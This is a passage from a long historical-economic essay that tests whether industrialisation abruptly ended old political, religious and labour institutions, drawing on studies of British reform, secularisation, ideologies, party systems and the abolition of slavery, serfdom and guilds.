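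The same two economists, Aidt and Franck, got a different result for MPs in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* They studied the vote of 22 March 1831, before the second election, when the Commons approved the principle of reform by 302 votes to 301. They found that rural riots in an MP's area had no influence on how he voted. Violence in towns had some influence, but petitions and peaceful meetings had more. MPs were also more likely to support reform if their county stood to gain seats. Perhaps rural riots frightened nearby voters more than MPs, most of whom lived elsewhere.

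The 1832 Reform Act also doesn't fit a simple version of the theory, because it didn't give the vote to the farm labourers who had rioted or to most factory workers. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, extending the vote to a minority does nothing to reassure the poor, who still can't set taxes. They say that a model with a middle class could allow for gradual reforms. In that case, Grey's government may have prevented a revolution by winning over the shopkeepers and manufacturers who might otherwise have led one.

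The reform of 1867 fits better because it made working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency. It followed a slump and a riot in Hyde Park. Some historians think the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli was only competing with the Liberals for votes. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that his Act raised the number of voters by 145% in the boroughs but only 45% in the counties, where his party was strong, and that the Conservatives lost the next election. Either he was not trying to win votes or he misjudged how to win them. Party rivalry probably affected the details of the reform even if unrest forced it.

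The theory has some support outside Britain. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report similar results from nineteenth-century Europe and from Africa. Fear of revolt seems to have been a cause of reform, though in 1831 it was one of several.

### Whether growth makes countries democratic

Rich countries are more likely to be democracies. A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve revolts, is that countries become democratic as they become rich. But the United States differs from Colombia in many ways besides income, and some of those differences may explain why it is both richer and more democratic.

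*Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) dealt with this by controlling for fixed differences between countries, in effect comparing each country with itself. If income matters, Colombia should become more democratic when Colombians grow richer, whatever happens in the United States. With this control, the link between income and democracy disappeared. Over the past 500 years, countries that grew richer did also become more democratic. Acemoglu and his co-authors think this is because some countries took a different path early on, which led to both wealth and democracy.

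Other economists disputed the method. A reply from the Kiel Institute, *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)*, argues that the method was bound to produce insignificant results and that a small change to it reveals a strong effect of income. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues repeated the analysis in a less restrictive form in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*. They found significant effects that differed between former colonies and other countries, so an average effect of zero could result from effects that cancel out.

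Boix's objection matters more for the Industrial Revolution. The main results of the 2008 paper cover the decades after 1960, when most of today's rich democracies had already industrialised and had the vote. Comparing Sweden in 1970 with Sweden in 1990 shows little about what happened when it stopped being a poor farming country. In *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011), Boix used data that start in the early nineteenth century. He removed fixed differences between countries, as the 2008 paper did, but found that higher income did make democracy more likely. The effect was smaller in countries that were already rich, and it depended on whether the great powers of the day favoured democracy.

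Boix's period suits the question better, although income figures for 1850 are much less reliable than those for 1970. Even if he is right, democracy became more likely over many decades, which is not an abrupt break. His finding also does not show which part of growth matters, because income, schooling, cities and trade unions mostly grew together.

### Revolutions without factories

The two most influential political revolutions of the age had little to do with domestic industry. The American colonies declared independence in 1776, 14 years before the first successful mechanised cotton mill opened in the United States. The French still had few factories when they overthrew their monarchy in 1792, and their armies then carried new laws across Europe.

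In Germany, by contrast, every man over 25 could vote for parliament from 1871, a wider franchise than Britain had before 1918, but parliament could not appoint ministers. The emperor chose the chancellor until the last weeks of the First World War, more than seventy years after Germany began industrialising. Japan's constitution of 1889 gave sovereignty to the emperor. In the 1930s, when Japan was a major industrial power, its army and navy increasingly controlled the government. American occupiers brought in a democratic constitution in 1947.

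A country could have a revolution without industry, and it could industrialise for two generations or more without becoming a democracy. Two points partly defend the idea that industrialisation broke the old political systems. First, France's early republic did not last. Kings and emperors ruled for most of the years from 1804 to 1870, and a republic survived only after France had begun to industrialise. Second, foreign industry can affect a country before it has any of its own. American steam warships arrived off Japan in 1853 and exposed the weakness of the shogun, the military ruler who governed in the emperor's name. The shogunate fell in 1868, four years before the model silk mill at Tomioka opened, so foreign industry probably did more than Japanese industry to end Japan's old political system.

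### War and ideas

Nearly half of the total rise in the share of British adults with the vote came in 1918. On Dahl's figures, the share was 30% in 1914 and 74% after the war. The old rules required most voters to have lived in the same place for a year, so many soldiers would have lost the vote by serving abroad. MPs could hardly defend that, and it was nearly as hard to refuse munitions workers the vote. In neutral Sweden, Conservatives accepted full democracy in November 1918, after an economic crisis and large protests, while revolutions were under way in Russia and Germany.

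War also decided which monarchs kept their thrones. Seven major powers had monarchs in 1914. The dynasties of Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia and the Ottoman Empire fell after leading their countries into military disaster, while the monarchs of Britain, Italy and Japan were on the winning side and stayed. Germany was far more industrial than the Ottoman Empire, yet both lost their rulers, so defeat is a much better predictor of who fell than industry. Industry still contributed, because railways and mass-produced shells made it possible to fight for four years with armies of millions, which exhausted the losers. But monarchies also fell without a world war, in Portugal in 1910 and China in 1912.

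The influence of ideas is harder to date. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that the Enlightenment, the eighteenth-century movement for reason and individual rights, persuaded elites to share power. By the early nineteenth century, educated Europeans had been reading Rousseau and Thomas Paine for decades, yet Swedish and German elites conceded democracy only after the First World War. This is a fair argument about elites, but Enlightenment ideas may still have influenced protesters. English rioters of the eighteenth century usually demanded cheaper bread, whereas the Chartists, a mass movement of British workers in the 1830s and 1840s, demanded the vote for all men. Hunger can explain why people protested, but it does not explain why the Chartists saw the vote as the remedy.

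Ideas probably mattered most in extending the vote to women, who were half of the adult population. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves attribute women's suffrage in Britain mainly to changed social values, since the suffragettes' campaign of bombs and arson never threatened a revolution. New Zealand, which had a mostly farming economy, gave women the vote in 1893, 35 years before British women could vote on the same terms as men.

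## Religions and political ideologies

Christianity, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism were the largest organised religions in 1750 and still are. Most of the political ideologies people name today are newer. Liberalism, conservatism, socialism and nationalism all took shape between about 1789 and 1850, while Britain was industrialising. This suggests that industrialisation replaced people's politics but not their religions.

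For religions, that contrast is based on membership. But a religion can lose worshippers or public power while most people still say they belong to it. Secularisation, the decline of religious belief, practice or authority, can therefore have different dates in the same country, depending on which of these is measured.

### The largest religions, then and now

The shares below come from Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025), which combines more than 2,700 censuses, surveys and population registers.

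| Group | Share of world population, 2010 | Share, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | 30.6% | 28.8% |
| Muslims | 23.8% | 25.6% |
| No religion | 23.3% | 24.2% |
| Hindus | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Buddhists | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| Jews | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| All others | 2.2% | 2.2% |

All four of the large religions of 1750 survive, so a forward count gives a survival rate of 100%. Smaller religions did much worse. By the usual estimates, about three-quarters of people in sub-Saharan Africa followed local religions in 1900, but only about one in eight did by 2010. Most of the rest had become Christian or Muslim. A count of the largest religions leaves out these losses, just as Kerr's list left out the universities that closed.

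China complicates even the claim about the largest religions. In 1750 it had more than a quarter of the world's people, most of whom honoured ancestors and local gods and visited Buddhist or Daoist temples without belonging exclusively to one religion. If these customs count as a single religion, it may have been the largest in the world. Pew Research Center now classes 90% of Chinese people as unaffiliated because they don't claim a formal religious identity, though some still take part in religious customs.

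Christianity has also shifted from Europe towards sub-Saharan Africa. In the early 1900s two-thirds of Christians lived in Europe and 1% in sub-Saharan Africa. By 2020 the shares were 22% and 31%. High birth rates in Africa explain much of this, but many western Europeans have also left the religion. Among adults under 55 worldwide, about three have left Christianity for every one who has joined. Christians fell below half of the population in Britain, France and Australia between 2010 and 2020. Christianity's survival worldwide is therefore little evidence of how it fared in the countries that industrialised first.

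### When the British stopped going to church

Britain has unusually long records of churchgoing. On Sunday 30 March 1851 the government counted attendance at churches and chapels across England and Wales, the only time it has ever done so. Horace Mann, the barrister who ran the census, arrived at 10.9 million attendances in a population of 17.9 million. Many people had gone to more than one service, though, and the forms didn't show how many. Mann decided to count everyone who came in the morning, half of those who came in the afternoon and a third of those who came in the evening:

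4.65 million + ½ × 3.18 million + ⅓ × 3.06 million = 7.26 million

That is about 40% of the population. Mann had little evidence for his fractions. The true figure could be anywhere from 26%, if everyone who came later in the day had also come in the morning, to 61%, if nobody went twice.

His rule probably undercounted the Nonconformists, the Protestants outside the Church of England, because they favoured evening services. Anglicans, however, accused Nonconformists of inflating their numbers by packing their chapels for the day. Some Anglican clergy refused to fill in the voluntary form. The count also fell on Mothering Sunday, when some people visited their families.

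Mann calculated that more than five million people could have gone to a service and chose not to, which shocked the Victorians. The historian K. S. Inglis later found that total attendances equalled about 50% of the population in the large towns and 71% elsewhere. The gap looks like an effect of industry, but we can't tell from a single census whether townspeople had given up going to church or had never had one nearby. Towns had grown much faster than the Church of England could divide its parishes and build churches.

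Membership figures collected in *Churches and Churchgoers* (1977), by Robert Currie, Alan Gilbert and Lee Horsley, suggest that at least some churches grew during early industrialisation. Methodists, who began as a revival movement inside the Church of England, had about 22,000 members in 1767, 87,000 in England in 1801 and nearly half a million in 1851. Their membership grew faster than the population until about 1840. The figures are hard to compare between churches, however. Methodists kept lists of committed members, while Catholics usually estimated everyone of Catholic background. The Church of England had no membership roll for most of the period, so *Churches and Churchgoers* uses the number of people who took communion at Easter.

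Callum Brown, a historian of religion, used these figures in *The Death of Christian Britain* (2001) to argue that Britain's secularisation was late and sudden. Membership relative to population rose for most of the nineteenth century and peaked in the early twentieth. It had fallen only modestly by the 1950s, when several churches were growing again. Brown dates the collapse to about 1963. Confirmations in the Church of England fell by roughly two-fifths between 1960 and 1970. He also studied magazines, obituaries and interviews, and concluded that until the collapse most people, especially women, still used Christian ideas to describe a good life. In his account, the churches collapsed when young women stopped seeing piety as part of being a respectable woman.

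Robin Gill, a theologian and sociologist, put the start of the decline much earlier. In *The Myth of the Empty Church* (1993), he compared local attendance counts and found that Anglican churchgoing in many towns had been falling since the 1850s and Nonconformist churchgoing since the 1880s. He partly blamed rivalry between the churches, which built far more seats than they had worshippers and left congregations with debts and half-empty buildings. The sociologist Steve Bruce also sees a long decline, which he attributes to modern life in general. He argues that people who live among many faiths find it harder to treat any one of them as obviously true, and that each generation passes on a little less religious belief than it received.

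Surveys of York support Gill and Bruce. The social researcher Seebohm Rowntree found church attendances equal to 35.5% of adults in 1901, 17.7% in 1935 and 13% in 1948. Attendance had therefore fallen by nearly two-thirds before the collapse Brown describes. Brown can reply that parents who stayed at home on Sundays still had their children baptised and sent them to Sunday school. Both sides may be right, because attendance fell first and people's sense of being Christian lasted until the 1960s.

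Neither date fits an abrupt break caused by industrialisation. The earlier one, the 1850s, is about eighty years after Arkwright's mill at Cromford. The collapse of the 1960s was abrupt, but mechanised industry was almost two centuries old by then.

### Schooling and piety in France and Germany

The British dates don't show what caused the decline. Economists have tried to find out by comparing places within one country.

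Almost everyone in France was Catholic, but some areas were much more devout than others. In 1791, the revolutionary government required priests to swear an oath to its new constitution for the Church. On average 42% refused, but the share ranged from about 4% in one department (a French administrative district) to 88% in another. Parishioners often pressed their priest to accept or reject the oath, so Squicciarini (2019), in *Devotion and Development*, uses refusals as a measure of local devotion.

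She then compared 83 departments. In 1866 devout departments had about as much industry as the rest, but they then fell behind. A department near the top of the range for refusals had about 9 percentage points fewer of its workers in industry in 1901 than one near the bottom. Squicciarini attributes this to schooling. Newer machines needed workers who knew some arithmetic, geometry and drawing. State schools taught these subjects, while Catholic schools concentrated on religion. Departments with more Catholic schools had less industrial employment about 10 to 15 years later, when the pupils had started work.

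Kelly (2021), in *Devotion or Deprivation*, objected that the richest regions industrialised and the poorest were the most devout. When he controlled for whether a department lay in the more prosperous north and east, the estimated effect of refusals fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The link also disappeared when he used other measures of piety, such as donations to the Church. The original estimate roughly halved when he used 1896, 1906 or 1911 instead of 1901. He found that Catholic orders had opened schools where public ones were scarce, especially for girls, so some children there might otherwise have had no schooling. Squicciarini had controlled for many regional differences and tried to isolate the effect of religion by using plague outbreaks from the sixteenth century, when disasters could turn people against the Catholic Church. But Kelly's results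 leave a good deal of doubt about whether Catholicism slowed French industry.

Squicciarini also found that the departments where the most clergy refused the 1791 oath still had the highest attendance at Sunday Mass in the 1950s. The regional pattern of devotion therefore survived French industrialisation. Attendance could still have fallen everywhere, since the ranking would be the same if every department had lost half its worshippers.

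Three economists tested the effect of schooling on religion in Germany, using figures for 61 cities, mostly at five-year intervals from 1890 to 1930. They compared enrolment in the advanced schools that prepared a minority of pupils for university with the Protestant churches' records of how many times people took communion each year. Communions fell by nearly a third over the period, although almost everyone was still a church member.

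When the economists compared each city with itself over the years, they found that communion fell as enrolment in advanced schools rose. A fairly large rise in enrolment (one standard deviation) went with a fall of about 1.5 communions per hundred Protestants, and the fall was largest about ten years after the rise. At any one time, cities with more pupils in advanced schools also had more communicants, but that might only mean that orderly or conservative cities valued both school and church. Earlier changes in communion didn't predict enrolment, so it is less likely that the decline of the churches caused the growth of the schools.

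Schooling accounts for only part of the change. In the 24 cities with figures for both 1890 and 1913, communions fell by 4.6 per hundred Protestants. If enrolment everywhere had grown as slowly as in a city near the bottom of the range, the fall would have been smaller by about 1.3 per hundred. Enrolment in schools that specialised in Latin and Greek was linked to lower communion at least as strongly as enrolment in schools that specialised in science, although the estimates were imprecise. The economists suspect that learning to question authority in general mattered more than learning particular scientific facts.

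The same study found no clear link between growth in a city's population or tax revenue and how often people took communion, which is evidence against the claim that industrialisation directly caused religious decline. If industrialisation did reduce churchgoing in Germany, it may have done so mainly by giving governments and parents a reason to expand schooling. People may also have taken communion less often without any change in their belief in God, which nobody measured at the time.

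### Decline from one generation to the next

Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues (2025), in *The three stages of religious decline around the world*, offer a way to reconcile Brown's late date with Gill's early one. They argue that successive generations give up the most demanding parts of religion first. People go to services less often, then religion becomes less important to them, and finally they stop calling themselves members. In Europe, attendance began to fall in the nineteenth century, but membership did not begin to fall until the 1960s.

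Pew Research Center's *How religion declines around the world* (2025) illustrates the stages of religious decline with three countries from a comparison of adults under 40 with older adults in 111 countries. In Senegal, 78% of older adults attend services weekly and the share of younger adults who do is 14 percentage points lower, but nearly everyone of any age is a Muslim who considers religion very important. In the United States, younger adults are less likely to attend services weekly, to consider religion very important and to belong to a religion. In Denmark, few people of any age attend services, but 79% of older adults belong to a religion and the share of younger adults who do is 26 points lower.

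A survey taken at one time can't show whether young people will become more devout as they age, so Stolz and colleagues also followed 17 countries through at least five rounds of surveys. They found the same order of decline and estimated that the whole process takes close to 250 years. If that is right and the process began in Europe around 1850, it will finish there around 2100.

That estimate extrapolates from about forty years of data to two and a half centuries, and assumes that every country changes at the same constant rate. South Africa doesn't fit the pattern, since it became more religious on all three measures. Russia, Georgia and other mostly Orthodox or Muslim countries with a communist past don't fit it either, probably because communist governments suppressed religion and nationalists later revived it. Younger Israelis are about as religious as older ones, partly because Orthodox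 Jewish families have more children. No Muslim-majority country has yet reached the third stage. Stolz and colleagues also point out that the world may become more religious for some time, since religious countries have higher birth rates.

They don't claim to know what starts the decline. Wealthier and better-educated countries tend to be further along, but the history of the United States is hard to reconcile with the idea that industrialization is the cause. The sociologists Roger Finke and Rodney Stark estimated that 17% of Americans belonged to a church in 1776, 37% in 1860 and 51% in 1906, by which time the country had the largest industrial economy in the world. Rapid religious decline came much later, with the Christian share of Americans falling from 78% in 2010 to 64% in 2020, though Pew Research Center reports that it may since have levelled off.

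### Churches and the state

The churches lost much of their public power while they still had most of their members. In England, nearly everyone except Jews and Quakers had to marry in an Anglican church until 1837. Church courts handled wills and divorces until 1857, and parishes could make Nonconformists pay for the upkeep of Anglican buildings until 1868. Parliament ended these powers 66 to 97 years after the Cromford mill opened, but it never disestablished the Church of England. The monarch is still the Church's supreme governor, and its bishops still hold up to 26 seats in the House of Lords.

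Governments elsewhere went further. Parliament disestablished the Anglican Church in Ireland from 1871 and in Wales from 1920. France stopped paying clergy under a law of 1905, and Sweden separated church and state in 2000. Industrialization does not explain several of these dates well. Most of Ireland was rural in 1871, and its Anglican Church lost its position because most Irish people were Catholics. American states began to disestablish their churches during the American Revolution, and Massachusetts was the last to finish, in 1833.

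During the nineteenth century the pope lost political power but gained authority within the Church. Italian troops took Rome on 20 September 1870, ending a papal state more than a thousand years old. Two months earlier, a council of bishops had declared that the pope could not err when he formally defined doctrine. By the early twentieth century he also appointed most Catholic bishops. In 1829 governments had chosen most of them, and outside his own territories the pope had freely appointed only about two dozen of more than 600. Railways, steamships and the telegraph made it easier for Rome to supervise distant dioceses, so industrial technology may have strengthened the pope's authority within the Church.

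In 1924, Turkey's new republic abolished the caliphate, Islam's most senior office, and sent the last caliph into exile. The number of Muslims kept growing, because people could go on praying and fasting without a caliph. A religion made up of many local communities can survive the loss of its central office, but a government usually can't.

### New religions

Many new religious movements began during the industrial period. Methodism had the closest ties to industry, although John Wesley began preaching outdoors in 1739, before the factories. His preachers did well in mining villages and new manufacturing districts where the nearest parish church was far away. Methodists became a separate church only after Wesley's death in 1791. British membership reached more than 800,000 in the early twentieth century. It then shrank along with that of the older churches, even though Methodists had adapted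 to early industrial society better than the Church of England had.

Joseph Smith founded the Mormon church in rural New York in 1830. Its missionaries reached the cotton town of Preston in 1837 and converted many English workers. Around 1850, the church had more members in Britain than in Utah. It now reports more than 17 million members, about 0.2% of humanity.

The Taiping movement in China grew faster and ended sooner. After repeatedly failing the civil service examinations, Hong Xiuquan read a Christian tract and concluded that he was the younger brother of Jesus. In 1851 he proclaimed a Heavenly Kingdom, and in 1853 his followers made Nanjing its capital. They banned opium and foot-binding and announced that all land would be held in common. The Qing dynasty retook the city in 1864, after a war in which at least 20 million people died. China had almost no modern factories, so industrialisation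 at home can't have caused the movement. Foreign trade may have contributed, since it brought missionaries and disrupted work in the south.

None of these movements displaced an old religion across a large country for long, so they lower the backward count of religions but not the forward count.

### Where the modern ideologies came from

The French philosopher Antoine Destutt de Tracy coined the word "ideology" in 1796. The names of the main ideologies came into political use over the next few decades, and large organisations adopted them much later.

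| Ideology | Early political use | An early mass organisation | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberalism | The *liberales* in Spain's parliament at Cádiz, by 1812 | National Liberal Federation, Britain, 1877 | 65 |
| Conservatism | The French journal *Le Conservateur*, 1818 | Primrose League, Britain, 1883 | 65 |
| Socialism | A British magazine that supported Robert Owen, 1827 | German Social Democratic Party, legal from 1890 | 63 |
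| Nationalism | Giuseppe Mazzini's Young Italy, 1831 | Irish National League, 1882 | 51 |

Choosing other dates would change the gaps by a decade or two. Young Italy, for example, marks the start of an organised movement, not of the word "nationalism", which a few writers had already used. But a mass party had little purpose until large numbers of men could vote, which in most of Europe happened after 1850. By 1912, when the German Social Democrats won more than a third of the national vote, the ideas had been circulating for about three generations, which fits the gradual reading.

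Industry explains the origin of socialism better than that of liberalism, conservatism or nationalism. Owen ran a cotton mill, and early socialists wrote about wages, competition and machinery. Liberalism got its name from politicians in Spain who wanted a constitution and a free press, at a time when the country had little industry outside Catalonia. Conservatives were mostly reacting to the French Revolution. The revolutionaries declared in 1789 that all sovereignty came from the nation. Gellner explains nationalism by industry's need for mass schooling, but French industry did not need it until decades later. Without factories, Europeans would probably still have argued about constitutions and nations, though they might have had much less to say about class.

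The names also make the ideologies look newer than they are. John Locke argued in 1689 that governments needed the consent of the governed. In 1649 the English Diggers farmed common land together and rejected private ownership of it. Edmund Burke, whom conservatives treat as a founder, was a Whig who died before "conservative" became a party label. Religions look more continuous by comparison because they have used the same names for centuries, however much their members' beliefs have changed.

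Not every ideology of the period lasted. The followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, who wanted scientists and industrialists to run society, broke up as an organised movement in the early 1830s. Robert Owen's model community at New Harmony, Indiana, failed within about three years. The French Legitimists, who wanted to restore the senior line of the Bourbons, were still a major party in 1871 but faded after their claimant died childless in 1883.

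The parties that survived changed their programmes. British Liberals of the 1860s wanted low taxes and a small state, yet the Liberal government elected in 1906 introduced old-age pensions and compulsory health insurance. The German Social Democrats formally abandoned Marxism in 1959. Both parties kept their names but gave up principles that their founders would have considered essential.

### Parties that outlived their quarrels

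In a well-known 1967 essay on western democracies, the political scientists Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan found that the party systems of the 1960s still reflected, with a few important exceptions, the social divisions of the 1920s. Many of the parties were older than most of their voters.

Lipset and Rokkan traced the parties to four conflicts. Two came from the building of nation-states:

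- the central government against regions with their own language or culture
- the state against the church, especially over schools

The other two came from the Industrial Revolution:

- landowners and farmers against manufacturers
- workers against employers

The workers' conflict produced a socialist or labour party almost everywhere. The first three conflicts varied more between countries, which explains why one country had a Catholic party and another a farmers' party.

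The parties then "froze" once nearly all men, and in many countries women, had the vote, because no large group was left for a new party to recruit. The existing parties had also built trade unions, newspapers, youth clubs and insurance funds around themselves. A Dutch Catholic in 1950 might read a Catholic newspaper, belong to a Catholic union and vote for the Catholic party, and changing one of these habits could cause trouble with friends and family. Several countries also adopted proportional representation around the time of the First World War, which let older parties keep seats they might otherwise have lost to the socialists.

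Later research partly supported Lipset and Rokkan. Richard Rose and Derek Urwin reported in 1970 that most western parties had gained or lost little support since 1945. Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair studied European elections from 1885 to 1985 and found that voters often switched parties but moved between left and right less and less. But the finding covers only countries that were democracies when Lipset and Rokkan wrote, and two of these, Germany and Italy, had been through dictatorships that banned the old parties.

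Many of the political arrangements that froze in the 1920s have since broken down. The Dutch Catholic party's share of the vote fell from 32% in 1963 to 18% in 1972, soon after Dutch Catholics began to leave the Church in large numbers. Italy's Christian Democrats, who had been in every government since the war, dissolved in 1994 after a corruption scandal. The French Socialists won the presidency in 2012 but received less than 2% of the presidential vote in 2022. The arrangements therefore lasted about fifty years in some countries and seventy in others. Conflicts that began before industrialization shaped voting for much of that time, which is hard to reconcile with the view that industrialization ended the old politics.

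### Communism and the older doctrines

Soviet communism is the clearest modern case of an ideology that gained and lost power quickly. The Bolsheviks, a small Marxist party, seized power in Russia in 1917. By the early 1980s communist parties governed about a third of the world's people. The communist governments of eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Few people expected this even in 1985, when the Soviet party had around 19 million members. Many had joined to help their careers, so membership was a poor guide to belief.

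The Russian Orthodox Church outlasted the Soviet government that had tried to destroy it. Soviet officials shot thousands of priests and closed nearly all of the churches, leaving only a few hundred open by 1939. In surveys, the share of Russians who called themselves Orthodox rose from 31% in 1991 to 72% in 2008, though only about 7% went to church every month.

Communist parties still govern China, Vietnam, Laos, Cuba and North Korea. In China, the party's organisation has survived better than its doctrine. The party has about 100 million members, but it has admitted private business owners since the early 2000s.

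The official doctrines of 1750 fared worse than either the religions of that time or the ideologies that came later. In 1750, most European kings claimed in some form that their authority came from God. In France, Charles X revived the full coronation ritual in 1825 and touched sick people to heal them, but a revolution removed him five years later. Wilhelm I of Prussia took his crown from the altar in 1861 to show that it came from God, and Russian law still included a divine command to obey the tsar in 1906. Defeat in the First World War ended both monarchies. British coins still describe the king as reigning by the grace of God, but ministers do not accept this as a reason to obey him.

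In China the equivalent was state Confucianism. The examinations for government posts dated from about 600, and for most of the time since the early fourteenth century they had tested candidates on an approved reading of the Confucian classics. The Qing government abolished them in 1905, and the dynasty fell in 1912. By its dates, this is one of the few abrupt breaks in the history of official doctrines, since China's first modern cotton mill had opened around 1890. But Chinese industry was still tiny, and the reformers were responding to military defeat by Japan in 1895 and by eight foreign powers in 1900. They wanted schools that taught science and engineering because other countries had already industrialised. Many Chinese families went on teaching their children Confucian duties after the examinations ended.

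## Slavery, serfdom, guilds and landed elites

Slavery, serfdom and guilds governed work more directly than religions and ideologies did. They determined who had to work for whom and who could enter a trade, so if industrialisation broke any institutions quickly, it should have broken these.

At first sight, the Industrial Revolution seems to have broken these institutions. The seven in the table had lasted between two and six centuries, and all ended between 1791 and 1888. The last legal step is the date when compulsory work or guild membership ended, which is often later than the best-known law.

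| Institution | Approximate start | First major law against it | Last legal step | Years between the two | Age at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilds, France | 12th century | 1776 | 1791 | 15 | 600 |
| Serfdom, Prussia | 1500 | 1807 | about 1850 | 43 | 350 |
| Serfdom, Austria | 1500 | 1781 | 1848 | 67 | 350 |
| Serfdom, Russia | 1649 | 1861 | 1883 | 22 | 230 |
| Slavery, British Caribbean | 1627 | 1807 | 1838 | 31 | 210 |
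| Slavery, United States | 1619 | 1780 | 1865 | 85 | 245 |
| Slavery, Brazil | 1530s | 1831 | 1888 | 57 | 350 |

The start dates are rough because custom usually became law over several generations. Legal abolition took about 46 years on average, partly because the first law often did little. Louis XVI's minister Turgot abolished the French guilds in 1776, but the king restored them a few months later. Brazil banned the import of slaves in 1831 but barely enforced the ban until 1850. Prussia formally ended serfdom in 1807, but peasants did not escape forced labour and their landlords' courts until about 1850 (Edwards 2021, *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*).

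### Whether factories ended them

The dates make local industry an unlikely cause. France had few factories in 1791. Prussia's first law came about thirty years before mechanised production spread through Germany, and Russia freed its serfs about thirty years before its heavy industry began to grow rapidly. Brazil was still mostly a coffee exporter in 1888.

The immediate causes of abolition were usually political or military. Revolutions ended the French guilds and Austrian forced labour. Prussia's government had debated reform for decades but acted only after Napoleon defeated the country in 1806. Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, and that year Alexander II told the Moscow nobility that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to end from below.

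Foreign industry had some influence on Russia's decision to free its serfs, because Britain and France had fought the Crimean War with steamships and modern rifles. Industry also helped decide the American Civil War, since the northern states made about nine-tenths of the country's manufactured goods. But factory owners did not simply replace unfree workers with hired ones in either case.

### Williams and Drescher on British slavery

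In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation of British abolition. He argued that profits from slavery had financed much of the Industrial Revolution, and that industrial Britain then had no more use for slavery. In his account, the Caribbean colonies began an irreversible decline after the American War of Independence. Their soil was worn out, their planters were in debt, and trade protection encouraged them to produce more sugar than they could sell. He concluded that Parliament ended the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833 because both had become a burden.

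Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, replied that Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, when British slavery was near the height of its potential. The historian David Brion Davis set out the evidence in The New York Review of Books. Trade between Britain and its Caribbean colonies grew sharply from the early 1780s to 1800. The colonies' share of British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline only well after 1807. Britain's navy also put it in a position to take over most of the world's slave trade.

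This evidence is strongest for 1807, so slavery might still have become unprofitable by 1833. But Parliament caused some of the later decline by banning the slave trade. Without new captives from Africa, the number of slaves fell by 10.8% in Jamaica and 25.3% in the newer sugar colonies before 1834. Even so, the British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil combined.

Drescher attributes abolition to a mass campaign. He claims that two-thirds of Manchester's eligible men signed a petition against the slave trade in 1787, and nearly 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation in 1833. Manchester was the centre of the cotton industry, so industrialisation may have helped by creating towns where campaigners could reach thousands of people. Davis objects that Drescher never shows how petitions changed MPs' votes, and Parliament had ignored a similar campaign against Catholic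 emancipation. The rebellion of tens of thousands of slaves in Jamaica at the end of 1831 probably mattered too, as did the Reform Act of 1832, which abolished some of the small boroughs that had given planters seats in the Commons.

A weaker economic explanation of abolition may still fit Drescher's figures. The historian David Eltis, whose book Davis reviewed, agreed with Drescher that abolition was expensive for Britain. But he noticed that employers had once favoured low wages and harsh vagrancy laws to keep people working. As the home market grew, they began to see higher wages as an incentive and workers as customers. They then saw forced labour as backward, even where it was profitable.

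### How the mills expanded slavery

Industrialisation at first greatly expanded slavery in the United States. British mills needed raw cotton, and until the end of the Civil War slaves grew almost all of it. The number of slaves in the country rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Over fifty years, slaveholders moved some 900,000 people from the eastern seaboard to newer land further south and west.

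Factories also cut the cost of the goods that slave traders exchanged for captives on the African coast. Davis reports that traders took about 2.25 million Africans to the Americas between 1811 and 1860, mostly illegally, while the British navy was trying to stop them.

The mills did not strictly need slavery. By about 1880 cotton was as cheap as it had been before the Civil War, although the people who grew it were now legally free. But demand for cotton had risen for seventy years before the war, and slaveholders fought to keep slavery when it was more valuable than ever. In 1850 there was little evidence that machines would make slavery obsolete.

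### German regions under French rule

If industry did not end serfdom and the guilds, their abolition may still have helped industry. The best-known test of this is *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson, 2011). Between 1792 and 1815, French armies occupied parts of Germany, where they abolished guilds and lords' privileges and introduced equality before the law. They chose these places for military and ideological reasons, not because they expected industry to grow there, so the occupation worked somewhat like an experiment.

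The four economists compared 19 German territories, of which France had ruled eight for between three and 19 years. They measured reform by adding up the years for which each of four changes had been in force: a civil code, the end of serfdom, the conversion of feudal landholding and the end of guilds. They then divided by four. In Brunswick, where the old dynasty returned after Napoleon's defeat and reversed much of what the French had done, the index for 1850 was

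(6 + 26 + 25 + 7) / 4 = 16

The average in 1850 was 32.4 in the occupied territories and 16.3 in the unoccupied ones west of the river Elbe. The economists measured prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. West of the Elbe, this share rose from 11.8% in 1800 to 43.6% in 1900 in the occupied territories, and from 8.5% to 35.6% in the unoccupied ones. By their main estimate, 19 years of French rule added about 12 percentage points to the share by 1900, though it had no visible effect by 1850.

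Acemoglu and Cantoni are confident that the reforms did no long-run harm, but they warn that the benefits are statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. The gap in urban share between the occupied and unoccupied territories widened from about three percentage points to eight, but the urban share grew proportionally faster in the unoccupied territories.

The main criticism of the original study is about its dates. Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, revised 31 of the 57 they checked. In the original study, for example, Westphalia loses its civil code in 1815 and has no other until 1900, but they argue that Prussia, which took over the region, never restored the old legal order. With the new dates, the index for 1850 averages 32.8 in the occupied territories, 28.5 in the unoccupied west and 32.0 in the east, which leaves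 little difference for French rule to explain. Only about 5% of Germans had lived under French rule for more than six years, and Kopsidis and Bromley think coal is a much better explanation for where industry grew.

The original study partly addressed this. Its results were similar without the Ruhr coalfield, and adjusting for how far east each territory lay made the estimates larger. But it covered only 19 territories. Edwards used data on hundreds of Prussian counties and found no favourable effect of French rule once he allowed for regional differences. The Rhineland was ahead before the French came, and its peasants mostly paid rent in cash.

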